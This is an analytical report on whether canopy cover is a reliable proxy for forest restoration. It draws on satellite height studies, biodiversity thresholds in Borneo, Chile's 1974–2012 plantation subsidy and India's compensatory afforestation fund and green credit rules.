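Canopy cover also leaves out height. From 2019 to 2023, a NASA instrument called GEDI on the International Space Station measured forest height by bouncing laser pulses off the treetops and the ground. In *Human degradation of tropical moist forests is greater than previously estimated* (2024), Bourgoin, Ceccherini and colleagues combined GEDI's measurements with a satellite record of forest disturbance since 1990. Selective logging, in which loggers take only some of the trees, reduced canopy height by 15% on average, and fire reduced it by 50%. Logged forest had regained little of its height after 20 years, and burned forest showed no recovery after 10.

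The canopy closes much sooner. In experiments in the Amazon, new growth beneath the surviving trees restored canopy closure to 70–80% within five years of a fire. A burned forest can therefore meet almost any canopy threshold at half its former height.

Clearing also damages the remaining forest next to it. Trees within about 200 metres of a field or road were 20% shorter on average than those deep inside the forest, because edges are drier and large trees die there. The effect extended as far as 1.5 kilometres in Asia. In total, it affected about 206 million hectares, or 18% of the world's remaining tropical moist forest.

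GEDI operated for too short a time to follow one forest through its recovery. Bourgoin and colleagues instead compared neighbouring forests that people had disturbed in different years, which assumes the forests were alike to begin with. The estimates would be somewhat off if, for example, loggers had systematically chosen the tallest stands.

Height is also only a proxy, and a shorter forest does not necessarily have fewer species. The best evidence on how much damage wildlife can tolerate comes from Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo. *Thresholds for adding degraded tropical forest to the conservation estate* (Ewers, Orme and colleagues, 2024) combined 127 surveys from a landscape that ranges from untouched rainforest to oil palm. The surveys provided enough records to analyse 1,681 taxa (species or slightly broader groups), including 590 plants, 161 birds and 635 invertebrates.

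For each taxon, the team estimated how the chance of finding it changed as the forest lost biomass. They recorded the point at which the chance first changed and the point at which it changed fastest. They also did this for 126 groups of species with similar ways of life, such as fruit-eaters. Two thresholds emerged from the places where these points accumulated:

- Below 29% biomass loss (95% confidence interval 25–35%), the forest keeps most of its ecological character and will probably recover if people leave it alone.
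- Above 68% (60–83%), many more species and groups reach their fastest rate of change, and recovery probably needs expensive help such as planting trees beneath the canopy.

No amount of logging was harmless, since about a quarter of the taxa responded as soon as any biomass was removed. Large animals and specialists such as the rhinoceros hornbill declined, while generalists such as the bearded pig became more common. The University of Reading's *Logged forests can still have ecological value* (2024) describes animal and plant communities above the second threshold as "scrambled" by extinctions and invasive species.

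These thresholds refer to biomass, which has no simple conversion to canopy cover, and the two can diverge widely after a fire. Bourgoin and colleagues found that fire removed about 60% of biomass in the Americas and Africa and 80% in Asia, again without recovery after ten years. Those losses are close to or beyond the 68% threshold, yet the canopies of these forests could be 70–80% closed. The comparison is rough because the threshold comes from logging at a single site in Borneo, and species in a burned Amazon forest may respond differently.

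Ewers and colleagues probably miss some of the losses too. They had to exclude nearly two-thirds of the 4,689 taxa in the surveys because these were recorded fewer than five times, and rare species may well be the most sensitive.

Forests elsewhere have suffered similar losses while still appearing as forest on maps. *The erosion of biodiversity and biomass in the Atlantic Forest biodiversity hotspot* draws on 1,819 field surveys in the remaining fragments of South America's Atlantic Forest. These fragments have 23–31% fewer tree species and 25–32% less biomass than expected without human damage. Losing that much biomass is equivalent to clearing another 55,000 to 70,000 square kilometres of forest.

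A fund that waits for the canopy to disappear may also act too late. Bourgoin and colleagues estimated that a degraded forest in the Americas had a 50% chance of being deforested once it had lost half its height. In Africa and Asia, degraded forests reached the same risk after losing 60% of their height. Funds could use height measurements to direct protection to these forests while they are still standing.

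### Forests without their animals

Hunters can remove most of a forest's large animals without felling a tree. In *Intact but empty forests?*, Benítez-López, Santini and colleagues (2019) used 3,281 records of mammal declines from local hunting studies to estimate losses across the tropics, based on how easily people can reach each place and how vulnerable each species is. By their estimates, mammal abundance had fallen by an average of 13%, with declines of more than 27% for medium-sized species and more than 40% for large ones. About half of tropical forest had lost at least a tenth of its mammals.

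Those are predictions for places that mostly have no surveys, and the losses recorded at individual sites can be much larger. *Measuring local depletion of terrestrial game vertebrates by central-place hunters*, a study from the Amazon, cites earlier work in which heavily hunted sites had less than 20% of the vertebrate biomass of unhunted ones. Species heavier than 2 kilograms can be almost absent from such sites.

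Ranking forests by canopy cover can put them in the wrong order for biodiversity. *Habitat degradation and indiscriminate hunting differentially impact faunal communities* compares moderately degraded forests in Southeast Asia with forests where hunters set large numbers of snares. Both had lost species, but the snared forests had lost more. Snares catch almost any animal that walks on the ground, so this result may not apply where hunters use guns and pursue a few valuable species. The comparison also doesn't cover severely degraded forest.

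The Sabah results are consistent with this. Hunting pressure there is low for the region, and Ewers and colleagues warn that similarly logged forests with more hunting would probably be in worse condition. A fund could therefore protect more wildlife in a logged forest with good rangers than in an unlogged one without them.

Losing the animals may eventually also damage the trees, because large mammals and birds spread seeds. But that damage would probably take decades to appear in the canopy. A verifier who wanted to detect the loss sooner would have to look for the animals directly, for instance with camera traps or sound recorders.

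### Planting trees on natural grassland

More canopy tends to mean more of the original ecosystem in rainforest, but it can mean less of it in natural grassland and savanna. Fire and grazing animals keep these landscapes open, and many of their plants need full sunlight.

Restoration maps have often labelled naturally open land as deforested. REDD-Monitor's *The trouble with trees* (2020) reports criticism of a global atlas that marked 900 million hectares of ancient grassland and savanna as having potential for tree planting. The atlas treated low tree cover as a sign of damage wherever the climate could support forest. It mapped the Serengeti and South Africa's Kruger National Park as deforested, although elephants, antelope and fire had kept both open for millions of years.

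In *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread* (2024), Kate Parr, an ecologist at the University of Liverpool, and colleagues compared each country's restoration pledge under AFR100, an African offshoot of the Bonn Challenge, with its area of natural forest. According to The Point, a Gambian newspaper, 18 countries had pledged more land than they had forest. Of the 133.6 million hectares pledged, 70.1 million were in non-forest ecosystems, mainly savanna and grassland, as were 52% of the projects already under way.

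Some of this is less alarming than it sounds, because pledged trees may not be planted and around half of the projects on grassland or savanna are agroforestry, which adds trees to land that people already farm. That presumably does less harm than planting trees on intact savanna, but it still carries some risk. Down To Earth's *Threat to African tropical grasslands by misguided tree planting, study warns* reports that almost 60% of the agroforestry projects use non-native species, some of which could spread.

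More recent work suggests that suitable land is scarce. Mongabay's *There's far less land available for reforestation than we think, study finds* (2025) covers a study in the journal *Science* which found that half of the 230 million hectares pledged worldwide for new forest by 2030 are in Africa, while only 4% of the continent is suitable. Africa covers about 3 billion hectares, so roughly 120 million are suitable, barely more than the 115 million pledged there. Governments could meet these pledges on suitable land only by planting nearly all of it, which is hardly realistic.

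Planting trees in the wrong place can also harm people. Parr told Mongabay, in *To benefit biodiversity, climate, restoring lost forests works best* (2025), that trees on savanna can increase fire risk, reduce drinking water and interfere with cattle ranching. In the same article, Cook-Patton, who studies reforestation, calls it a misconception that planting trees automatically creates habitat. Animals may not use a new forest if it is too far from existing habitat or if too few of them are left nearby.

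One remedy is to count new canopy only where forest would grow naturally. Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues (2025) include this condition in their definition of reforestation in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*. A fund that did this would depend on a map of natural vegetation, and they note that five of the best-known maps of reforestation potential have drawn heavy criticism. They also found few places where reforestation would meet several goals at once, so land that is good for carbon may not be the best for wildlife.

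### When canopy cover is a good guide

Canopy cover is most useful for detecting clearing. In Sabah, many species that had survived heavy logging began to disappear when people removed the last 20% or so of the biomass. So when a natural forest loses its canopy, a fund can be fairly sure that the forest has lost much of its wildlife too. Even after 20 years, forest regrowing on cleared land had only 43% of the biomass of intact forest, according to Bourgoin and colleagues.

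This is true even if a plantation follows, as long as the verifier looks often enough. Eucalyptus growers in Sichuan typically harvest after six or seven years, and the canopy closes before then. A verifier who compared images taken ten years apart might see closed canopy in both and miss the clearing in between. Annual images would probably show it.

A test that accepts some logged forest also has advantages over one that accepts only pristine forest. Of the 811 taxa that Ewers and colleagues found in unlogged forest, 28% became more common with logging and 14% became less common. Some of the increases are undesirable, since logging at the site has helped non-native rodents and plants to spread. But a fund that paid only for untouched forest would give governments no reason to protect lightly logged forest that still has most of its species. *A global assessment of plant and animal community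 responses*, which draws on 182 studies, found that selective cutting reduces biodiversity less than more intensive forestry does.

This is an argument for including forest that has lost up to about 30% of its biomass. However, Ewers and colleagues suggest limiting timber extraction to perhaps 10%, because falling trees and logging roads destroy so much other vegetation.

Plantations have some value for wildlife too. The 2022 global comparison implies that a typical species is about 71% as abundant in a plantation as in native forest. For plantations that are at least 40 years old or abandoned, the figure is about 85%. In Sichuan, mixed plantings had more winter birds than the fields they replaced. If the alternative is a bare field, an increase in canopy cover may benefit some species even when the trees are planted.

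Plantations held more than three times as much wood as restored native forests of similar age. Andrew Balmford, one of the senior researchers on the 2022 paper, told the University of Cambridge that this could spare richer forests elsewhere from logging. It would work only if someone then protected those forests.

Natural regrowth gives canopy cover more support. Houphouët, Sangne and colleagues (2026), in *Regenerating forests around Taï National Park sustain biodiversity despite constrained floristic recovery*, surveyed 125 plots of regrowing forest in and around a national park in Côte d'Ivoire, along with 15 plots of old growth. Farmers or miners had abandoned the regrowing plots between 9 and 26 years earlier. The team modelled recovery as

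*X*(*t*) = *X*₀ + (*X*∞ − *X*₀)(1 − e^(−λ*t*))

where *X*₀ is the starting value, *X*∞ is the old-growth value, *t* is the number of years since abandonment and λ is the speed of recovery. For tree diversity, which reflects how many species there are and how evenly they share the plot, λ was 0.06. For composition, meaning how closely the species match those of old growth, it was 0.03. At those rates, 20 years of regrowth closes about 70% of the gap in diversity but only 45% of the gap in composition. Recovery was faster where old trees had survived the farming.

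Canopy that returns naturally indicates real recovery, and its age gives a rough idea of how much has recovered. A fund could learn a lot from knowing when the canopy came back and whether anyone planted it.

Biomass would be an unreliable measure of biodiversity. *Restoration Contexts and Trends in the Brazilian Atlantic Forest* (Oliveira, Soares-Filho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies and found that tree plantations tended to gain carbon faster than other kinds of restoration but did less for biodiversity. In one set of naturally regrowing fragments, carbon had reached only about a fifth of the level in primary forest after three decades, while several measures of biodiversity had recovered much better. If a fund meant to support biodiversity paid by biomass, it would overpay for the plantations relative to these fragments.

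The usefulness of canopy cover also depends on scale. Landsat-based maps can miss disturbances smaller than 0.09 hectares, the size of a single pixel. This may partly explain why forest that looked undisturbed but lay within 120 metres of logged or burned areas was 15% to 22% shorter than intact forest. A total for a whole region can also hide changes like those in eastern Canada. Oliveira and colleagues found that even a real increase in cover did not necessarily restore water regulation or protect soil where forest remained fragmented.

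Canopy cover is most informative between those scales, for tracking yearly changes in patches of at least a few hectares on land already mapped as natural forest. It is a poor way to compare two standing forests. A fund can also get more information from the same images by reporting all clearing without subtracting regrowth. In eastern Canada, the net figure was a 6.5% gain, but reporting clearing separately would have shown more than 3 million hectares of clear-cutting, nearly a quarter of the region.

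## Chile's plantation subsidies from 1974 to 2012

For almost four decades, Chile paid landowners to plant trees, and before paying it mainly checked that the trees had survived. Between 1986 and 2011, the country's plantations doubled in area and its native forest shrank by 13%. It is less clear how much of this the payments caused, or whether the subsidy law failed by its own standards.

### What the law paid for

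The military government issued Decree Law 701 in October 1974, about a year after its coup. Cabaña Chávez's history for the state forestry agency CONAF, *Reseña histórica de la aplicación del DL 701, de 1974* (2011), traces the law to a plan that the timber industry's association, CORMA, had proposed to an earlier president. The economy minister, who had once led CORMA, asked the association's lawyer to come to the ministry and draft the core of the text.

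The state repaid 75% of the net cost of planting, once for each piece of land. It also helped pay for pruning, dune stabilisation, guards, fences and firebreaks. Owners received tax relief and a guarantee that the government would not expropriate their land, which mattered a great deal after the recent land reform.

To qualify, an owner asked CONAF to class the land as mainly suited to forestry. The law's original text (copy from the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile) covers land that is technically not arable, whether or not it has vegetation. A steep slope under native forest could therefore be classed this way as easily as a bare one.

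CONAF then paid if at least 75% of the trees were alive a year or more after planting. This was a good test of whether someone had planted trees, and it was the same for every species. Radiata pine, a fast-growing tree from California, still made up 98% of the area subsidised from 1975 to 1977. About half of the rest was forage shrubs, mostly in the dry north.

From 1976 to 1997 the state spent $133 million subsidising planting on about 944,000 hectares. Critics said that most of the benefit went to large companies. In 1995 the president told Congress that the law had left out small owners and concentrated forestry in a few hands. Small owners were left out partly because they had to pay for the planting first and wait at least a year for the refund, which was hard for poor farmers.

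Congress renewed the subsidy in 1998 and directed more of it towards small owners and eroded soils. By 2011 the subsidy covered 90% of costs on a small owner's first 15 hectares, 75% for medium-sized owners and 50% for the largest.

### Weak protection for native forest

The law barred subsidies for some land that had been native forest. In a 2020 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Robert Heilmayr, Cristian Echeverría and Eric Lambin report that lax enforcement and tight budgets made this ban largely ineffective. In several documented cases, companies and other owners cleared native forest, temporarily used the land for another purpose, such as farming, and then planted trees on it.

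Ministerio de Agricultura's *Decreto Ley 2565* (1979), which replaced the original text and has since been amended many times, shows why this was hard to stop. Anyone who wanted to fell native forest needed a CONAF-approved management plan and normally had to replant an equal area. But on land outside the forestry class, owners could clear forest without replanting if the purpose stated in the approved plan was farming.

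If CONAF did not object to a management plan within 120 days, the plan counted as approved. After 1998, the same rule applied to requests to classify land, usually after 60 days, and to requests for payment after 180 days. An overstretched office could therefore wrongly accept applications without anyone looking at the land.

The 1998 amendments also required inspectors to get permission from whoever managed the land, or a court's help, to enter it. They gave the state only two years to prosecute a violation, so an owner who cleared forest illegally and grazed cattle there for more than two years could no longer be prosecuted for the clearing.

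The protection did not cover some native woodland. The 1998 text defined forest as having more than 25% canopy cover, or 10% in dry areas, and it let owners plant over existing trees and shrubs that were not fit to manage. In 1992, 18 years after the subsidy began, a presidential instruction had tightened the rules somewhat by prohibiting the replacement of five types of native vegetation.

### How paying for planted trees can reduce native forest

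Suppose an owner has a hectare of native forest that will yield firewood worth $900 in today's money. Pine would yield timber worth $1,600 but cost $800 to plant, leaving $800, so the owner keeps the native forest. A 75% subsidy refunds $600 of the planting cost. Pine now leaves $1,400, so the owner clears the forest to plant it.

If CONAF reliably refused to pay for pine on cleared native forest, pine would be worth $800 again and the owner would keep the forest. But the owner might be able to clear the land, graze it for a few years and then present it as bare land. Even if the delay cost $200, pine would still be worth $1,200.

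A neighbour has an abandoned pasture where native trees are starting to return. Pine would grow poorly there and bring in only $700, a loss of $100 after planting costs. The subsidy turns that loss into a $500 profit, so the neighbour plants pine. This prevents a native forest from growing back, even though nobody has felled a forest or broken a rule.

A third owner has native forest on better soil, where pine would yield $2,000. That leaves $1,200 without any subsidy, so this owner would have replaced the native forest anyway, and the $600 subsidy is extra income.

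CONAF's inspector would find living pines on all three properties and could correctly certify each one. Learning what the subsidy achieved requires estimating how many owners are like the third.

### Chile with and without the subsidy

Heilmayr and colleagues made that estimate for 1986 to 2011. They placed a grid of points one kilometre apart over central and southern Chile, where 98% of the country's plantations are. They removed points in cities, parks and places with missing data, which left 112,217. Satellite maps showed whether each remaining point was native forest, plantation, shrubland or farmland in 1986, 2001 and 2011.

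They then estimated how owners respond to profit. In their model, the probability that land in use *j* changes to use *k* is

*P*(*j*→*k*) = e^(*V*ⱼₖ) / Σₗ e^(*V*ⱼₗ)

where *V*ⱼₖ is a score for that change and the sum covers all four possible uses, including staying the same. The score depends on the profit from the new use, the quality of the land and the region. A subsidy raises the score for plantations, which lowers the probability of every other use. The model therefore shows some loss of native forest whenever owners there respond to plantation profits at all. The data indicated that they did, and determined by how much.

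The team ran 1,000 simulations of each of three histories. In the first, owners could get the subsidy on any land, including native forest. In the second, there was no subsidy. In the third, owners could get the subsidy, but not for planting on native forest, as if CONAF had enforced that restriction perfectly.

| Difference from no subsidy, 2011 | No enforcement | Perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|
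| Plantations | +41,500 ha | +29,300 ha |
| Native forest | −12,200 ha | −1,700 ha |
| Plantations and native forest together | +29,300 ha | +27,600 ha |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground | −46,000 t (±87,000) | +573,000 t (±84,000) |
| Species richness (standard deviations) | −0.0016 | −0.0004 |

*Forgetting the Forest for the Trees*, UC Santa Barbara's summary of the study, also reports that the subsidy increased tree cover. But the subsidy reduced native forest and did not increase stored carbon. A hectare of rainforest in the southern region of Los Ríos holds 146 tonnes of carbon above ground, compared with an average of 37 tonnes in nearby plantations. In parts of central Chile, plantations hold more carbon than the native woodland, so the national effect on stored carbon was close to zero.

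For biodiversity, the team combined Chilean field studies that counted species in different kinds of land. They estimated that a native forest site has 14–41% more plant species than a similar plantation site. They then averaged species richness over the whole region, weighted by the area in each land use. The subsidy's effect on this average is tiny because it changed the use of so little land, but it accounts for nearly 4% of the biodiversity that Chile lost through habitat loss in those years.

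Perfect enforcement of the ban on clearing would have prevented 86% of the subsidy's damage to native forest and 78% of its damage to species richness. The remaining damage came mostly from planting on shrubland and poor farmland where native forest would have returned, which such a ban cannot prevent.

Total tree cover hardly differs between the two versions of the subsidy. A fund that judged them by tree cover alone would have rated the version without enforcement slightly higher, even though that version did far more harm to native forest.

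The effects are small because most owners would have planted anyway. In the simulation with the subsidy, plantations grew by 1.27 million hectares, but the subsidy caused only 3.3% of that growth. Each hectare planted because of the subsidy therefore cost the state about 30 times the average payment of $447. The subsidy also caused less than 5% of the net loss of 260,000 hectares of native forest.

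These figures are less certain than they look. The margins of error in the table cover only the uncertainty in the average of 1,000 simulations, not errors in the model itself. The maps start in 1986, so the study misses the subsidy's first 12 years, a period in which local studies found widespread conversion of native forest to plantations. The team also had no records of which properties received money, so they had to assume that the subsidy had the same effect as any other increase in profit of the same size.

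In *Are forest plantation subsidies affecting land use change and off-farm income?*, Bopp, Engler and colleagues (2020) found that the subsidy led small forest owners to plant more trees. They report that the new plantations mainly replaced pasture, but also crops and some native forest.

### Whose purpose the law defeated

The law had aims other than restoring Chile's forests, though its results look like a clear failure by that measure. Cabaña Chávez cites two from a 1978 thesis: to supply raw material by creating more plantations on unproductive land, and to conserve natural resources and protect degraded areas. He judges that the economic aim was the main one.

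The government wanted wood, so pine plantations were an intended result of the subsidies. Surviving trees are a reasonable proxy for future timber, and accepting pine was consistent with the law's purpose. People who object to the pines themselves are rejecting that purpose. In UC Santa Barbara's summary, Echeverría says that future subsidies should promote the recovery of the natural ecosystems that Chile has lost. That would require a different law, because better checks by CONAF would not have turned this one into a restoration programme.

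The law failed one of its own aims when owners used the subsidy to replace native forest. Cabaña Chávez describes two aims, to preserve the forests that existed in 1974 and to bring new land into planting. A live pine on recently cleared native forest met the subsidy's test but defeated the first aim. Such cases were false acceptances by the standards of the people who wrote the law, and better enforcement could have prevented most of them.

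It is unclear whether the law met its aim for soil. Farmers had burned some five million hectares of southern forest to clear land for crops, causing severe erosion, and pines may well have held the soil better than no trees would have. The Cámara de Diputados, Chile's lower house, asked the president to extend the subsidy for areas that were eroding or turning to desert. But CONAF's count of surviving trees did not measure the condition of the soil. A 1994 evaluation for the finance ministry described measuring the ecological effects of forests as extremely complex and costly.

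That 1978 account did not list carbon among the aims, so it would be unfair to say that the subsidy's poor result for carbon showed a failed proxy in 1974. This changed when Chile made its 2015 climate pledge to expand forests by 100,000 hectares conditional on renewing the law. The renewed law would have used the same test for a climate purpose it was not designed to serve.

None of this makes the law's original purpose good. An industry lawyer drafted the text, a junta imposed it by decree, and Chileans who wanted something else from their forests had no vote on it.

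### The industry's defence

Plantations replaced some native forest, so the industry's defenders were only partly right to say that they had colonised degraded soil instead. Estimates circulating in the 1990s put the area of native forest lost this way at 130,000 to 200,000 hectares. In the simulation with the subsidy, 22% of the land that became plantation between 1986 and 2011 had been native forest, 33% shrubland and 45% farmland.

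The economic case is stronger. Forest exports rose from about $500 million in 1987 to $1.56 billion in 1994, and the sector directly employed 133,000 people in 1997. Native forest's share of the industry's wood fell from 80% in the early 1960s to less than 10% by about 1980. NOVUS, a consultancy working for CONAF, estimated that the law had made Chile $156 million richer by 1994. It also advised those involved to focus their publicity on the parts of the law that nobody disputed.

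But these figures don't show how much of the industry's growth the subsidy caused. Estimates in earlier evaluations ranged from no significant effect on planting to a modest increase. The 1994 evaluation for the finance ministry concluded that the subsidy in its existing form no longer made economic sense.

Some in the industry replied that the subsidy had worked by making investors less afraid of risk and had added little to profits. If so, Heilmayr and colleagues may have missed much of its effect, because they modelled it only as extra profit. The subsidy would then have contributed more to the timber industry than they estimated, and probably more to the loss of native forest.

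### What replaced the law

Payments for new planting ended in 2012, and no similar subsidy has replaced them. Chile's deputy agriculture minister said new planting fell from an average of about 44,000 hectares a year in 2003–2012 to 2,300 in 2013–2025, according to GDA's *Anuncian medidas para impulsar sector forestal*, an article from the newspaper El Mercurio.

Annual planting therefore fell by 95%. If the subsidy had caused only 3.3% of planting, ending it should have reduced planting by only about 1,400 hectares a year. The minister also blamed regulation, markets and public hostility to forestry, and owners may have been running out of suitable land. Even so, the size of the fall is a reason to suspect that the subsidy mattered more than the simulations suggest.

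Chile has had a separate Native Forest Law since 2008, but the government says the law's weaknesses have held back the recovery and management of native forest. A 2020 tax reform made a more promising change to Decree Law 701. Land in the forestry class is now exempt from land tax if native forest covers at least 30% of it, whereas the original law exempted it regardless of what grew there.

Chile is preparing a new law to promote forestry, and people already disagree about its purpose. *Las propuestas de las forestales para la ley de fomento* (Vera, 2026) reports that the industry wants state finance, an insurance fund and a commitment to use wood in public works and housing. *Ley de Fomento Forestal ¿para qué y para quiénes?* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, calls for a law that protects water supplies and moves the industry towards restoring native forest.

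CONAF's director told El Mercurio that the new law would differ from the old one and might draw on carbon credits. A regional manager at CORMA welcomed credits for pine and eucalyptus plantations. To pay only for the carbon that plantations added, the state would have to subtract what the land would have stored without them, including in any native forest that was growing back.

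## India's compensatory afforestation fund and green credits

Unlike Chile, which paid landowners to plant trees, India charges developers who clear forest and uses the money to plant replacements. Its forest departments have long had planting targets, but decades of planting in one Himalayan district added no measurable canopy. A newer scheme, the Green Credit Programme, at first rewarded companies for the number of trees they planted. It now requires 40% canopy cover, so companies are no longer rewarded for seedlings that die, but the change may increase the damage to natural grassland.

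### From clearing to replanting

A company that wants to build a mine or road in a forest needs approval under the Forest (Conservation) Act of 1980 and pays two main charges. The first pays for planting trees elsewhere, normally on an equal area of non-forest land, according to Chronicle India's *Compensatory Afforestation Fund*. The second is the forest's "net present value", an assessed price for the services the forest would have provided. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Compensatory Afforestation Fund Act (Act no 38 of 2016)* lists flood moderation and carbon storage among these services.

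State officials held much of this money for years. The environment ministry set up an authority to manage it in 2004, but the authority was still not operating in 2006, when the Supreme Court ordered a temporary body to collect the money. *The Compensatory Afforestation Fund Act, 2016* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2016) created a permanent national fund and one for each state, each under a Compensatory Afforestation Fund Management and Planning Authority (CAMPA). The state funds receive 90% of the payments and the national fund 10%. In August 2019, the central government transferred about 474 billion rupees of accumulated payments, then worth about $6.6 billion, to 27 states.

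Each state's forest department submits a yearly plan, receives money from the fund and does the planting. It is also the main source of information on whether the trees have grown.

### What auditors found

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has examined several of the state funds. In the northern mountain state of Himachal Pradesh, 1.7 billion rupees, or 20% of the money approved for 2016–2022, went unspent, according to Himachal Scape. Business Standard's *CAG flags misuse, delays in Uttarakhand's compensatory afforestation funds* reports that local forest offices in neighbouring Uttarakhand diverted 139 million rupees to uses such as tiger safari work and building renovation. The CAG also found that Uttarakhand had planted a smaller area than it reported.

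When the auditors checked the planting sites by satellite, they found a less obvious problem than misspent money. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Geospatial Studies on Compensatory Afforestation* covers 22 sites in Himachal Pradesh, totaling 290 hectares. The auditors' consultants laid the site boundaries over earlier forest maps, mostly from 2009, made by the government's Forest Survey of India.

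When a state uses degraded forest for replacement planting, the rules require canopy cover below 40%. Across the 22 sites, 47% of the area already had denser canopy than that, 36% was not forest, and only 17% was open, degraded forest. The government's online register nevertheless listed every site as degraded forest. The auditors counted both the denser forest and the non-forest land as breaches, though planting may add the most canopy on treeless land.

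At a site near Shahpur, 71% of the land was already dense forest in 2009, and 93% was green in 2020. A verifier who looked only at the 2020 image would have judged the planting a success.

Fifteen of the 22 sites were not in the places the government had approved. One site recorded as 42 hectares measured 18.7 hectares. The auditors selected the sites by judgement, partly according to which data they could get, so these figures may not hold for the whole state.

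The state's chief forester suggested that the Forest Survey had probably mistaken thickets of lantana, an invasive shrub, for dense forest. The auditors called this speculative because the Survey checks its maps on the ground. If the chief forester was right, some of the planting may have been legitimate, but the national forest map wrongly shows lantana as dense forest.

### How orchards can replace forest in the national total

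The Forest Survey counts land as forest cover if it is at least one hectare with at least 10% canopy cover, regardless of ownership, use or tree species. Mango orchards and eucalyptus plantations both qualify, whereas FAO's definition excludes orchards as farmland. The Survey maps only existing canopy, so it leaves out a clear-felled hillside until the trees grow back, while FAO's definition still includes it.

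Suppose a company clears 500 hectares of natural forest for a mine, while farmers in another state plant 500 hectares of mango. Once the mango trees cover a tenth of the ground, the national total for forest cover returns to its previous level. The company's replacement planting could fail completely without affecting this result.

The total can also stay the same while forests thin. The Survey classes forest cover as very dense (at least 70% canopy), moderately dense (40–70%) or open (10–40%), and counts forest land below 10% separately as scrub. *Guidelines for using the afforestation raised over degraded forest lands* (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) cites Survey figures showing that 40,709 square kilometres of dense forest on officially recorded forest land became open forest between 2011 and 2021, an area about the size of Switzerland. This did not reduce total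 forest cover, because open forest still counts towards it. Thinning reduced the total only on the 5,573 square kilometres that became scrub.

Those are gross losses, and other forest may have grown denser in the same years. The density classes do show the thinning, but they do not separate natural forest from plantations.

### Decades of planting in Himachal Pradesh

Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, tested whether planting had increased canopy in Kangra, a district of Himachal Pradesh. They studied planting under several government programmes, so the results concern state planting in general, not just the compensation fund.

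The researchers expected Kangra to be a favourable case. Local government works comparatively well there, and villagers have a long history of managing forests with the state. Himachal Pradesh has banned the felling of green trees since 1986, and the forest department fences off new plantations for five years.

The team randomly chose 60 of 181 village councils, called panchayats, and mapped 430 plantations established between 1965 and 2018. They then used Landsat images from six dates between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each plantation had more than 40% canopy cover. Their basic model was

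*y*ᵢₚₜ = *α* + Plant(*τ*) + *θ*ₚₜ + *ε*ᵢₚₜ

where *y* is the share of plantation *i*, in panchayat *p*, that had more than 40% canopy in year *t*. Plant(*τ*) is the difference associated with being *τ* years past planting, with negative values for the years before it. The term *θ* absorbs anything that affected a whole panchayat in a given year, such as a drought, *α* is a constant and *ε* is the remaining error. In effect, the model compares older plantations with younger ones, and with land that nobody had planted yet, in the same panchayat and year. The team also adjusted for slope, elevation, size and distance from a road.

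Older plantations had no more dense canopy than new ones, even after 20 years. The trend after planting was statistically indistinguishable from the trend before it. The team also found no sign that planting had halted a decline, which would have appeared as canopy falling before planting and levelling off afterward.

Twenty-year-old plantations had about 10% less broadleaf tree cover than newly planted ones, and villagers prefer broadleaf trees for firewood and animal fodder.

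The benefits to villagers were small too. In a survey of 2,400 households, 42% used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those users rated their dependence on plantations as medium or high. Older plantations had slightly more users. A 35-year-old plantation averaged 0.61 more firewood users among the surveyed households than an 11-year-old one.

The 40% cut-off could miss some real growth, since a plantation that thickened from 15% to 35% canopy, or from 45% to 70%, would show no change. The maps for the 1990s are also less reliable because the team had no detailed images from that time to check them against. Still, a large increase over two decades would probably have shown up.

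Coleman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. Farms and pastures take up most of the open land, so foresters mostly plant where trees already stand, as the auditors found elsewhere in the state. Forest departments also reward staff for meeting planting targets, which gives them a reason to choose trees that survive neglect over trees that people want.

The number of plantations in the sample rose steadily after 1980, but dense canopy did not increase. An official who tracked planting would have seen progress throughout.

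### The first green credit rules

The central government created the Green Credit Programme in October 2023 to reward voluntary environmental work. Tree planting was the first activity to get detailed rules, in the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Methodology for calculation of Green Credit in respect of Tree Plantation* (2024).

Forest departments listed degraded land, which could include open forest, scrub and wasteland, in blocks of at least five hectares. A company paid for the planting of a block, and the forest department then had two years to plant it and certify the work complete. After an evaluation, the programme's administrator could issue one credit per tree if the block had at least 1,100 trees per hectare.

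That density gives each tree about nine square metres, with a spacing of three metres, which is common in timber plantations. Mongabay India's *Green credit scheme's methodology doesn't inspire confidence among experts* (2024) reports that some ecologists thought such dense planting could worsen the degradation it was meant to repair.

The rules refer to trees "planted" in one paragraph and trees "grown" in the next, but they set no minimum survival period. A company could therefore earn credits for seedlings that died the following summer, then use those credits to meet its legal duty to replace forest it had cleared.

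### What the 2025 revision repairs

The ministry replaced these rules in August 2025. Companies can now earn credits only after five years of restoration and only if canopy cover has reached 40%, according to The Week's *Govt links green credits for tree plantation to survival canopy cover* (2025). Each new tree more than five years old then earns one credit. The ministry's September guidelines repeat both conditions and require a mix of native species suited to the site.

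The new norms are an improvement because dead seedlings earn no credits and, without the 1,100-tree minimum, foresters can plant fewer trees where the soil is poor. Companies also can no longer trade credits. The Tribune's *Centre notifies new norms for Green Credit, ties it to canopy density* reports that they can transfer credits only between a parent company and its subsidiaries, and that designated agencies must verify each claim.

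The new 40% threshold is the same one Coleman and colleagues used. Planting in Kangra did not move land across it, so most such planting would earn no credits under the new rules unless the land was already above 40%. Almost half the area in the auditors' satellite check was above 40% before planting, so the programme needs a reliable canopy measurement from before planting as well as one from five years after.

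Some of the old system may also survive, because activities carried out or approved before the change remain valid, according to Woo's *India Revises Green Credit Methodology of Tree Plantation Activity*.

### Scrub and grassland

A canopy threshold is a poor test for naturally open land. According to a 2025 Mongabay India commentary, *The Green Credits Programme needs to look beyond its tree centric approach*, more than half of the planting blocks are in open natural ecosystems, such as grassland, savanna and scrub.

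On dry grassland, the 2025 rules may do more harm than the 2024 rules they replaced. Under the old rules, a company could plant seedlings, collect its credits and lose most of the trees, after which the grass might recover. Now it gets credits only once trees cover 40% of the ground, and by then they will have shaded out much of the grass. Requiring native species does not solve this, because native trees cast shade too. Even a verifier who applied the rule correctly would approve plantations that had destroyed the grassland.

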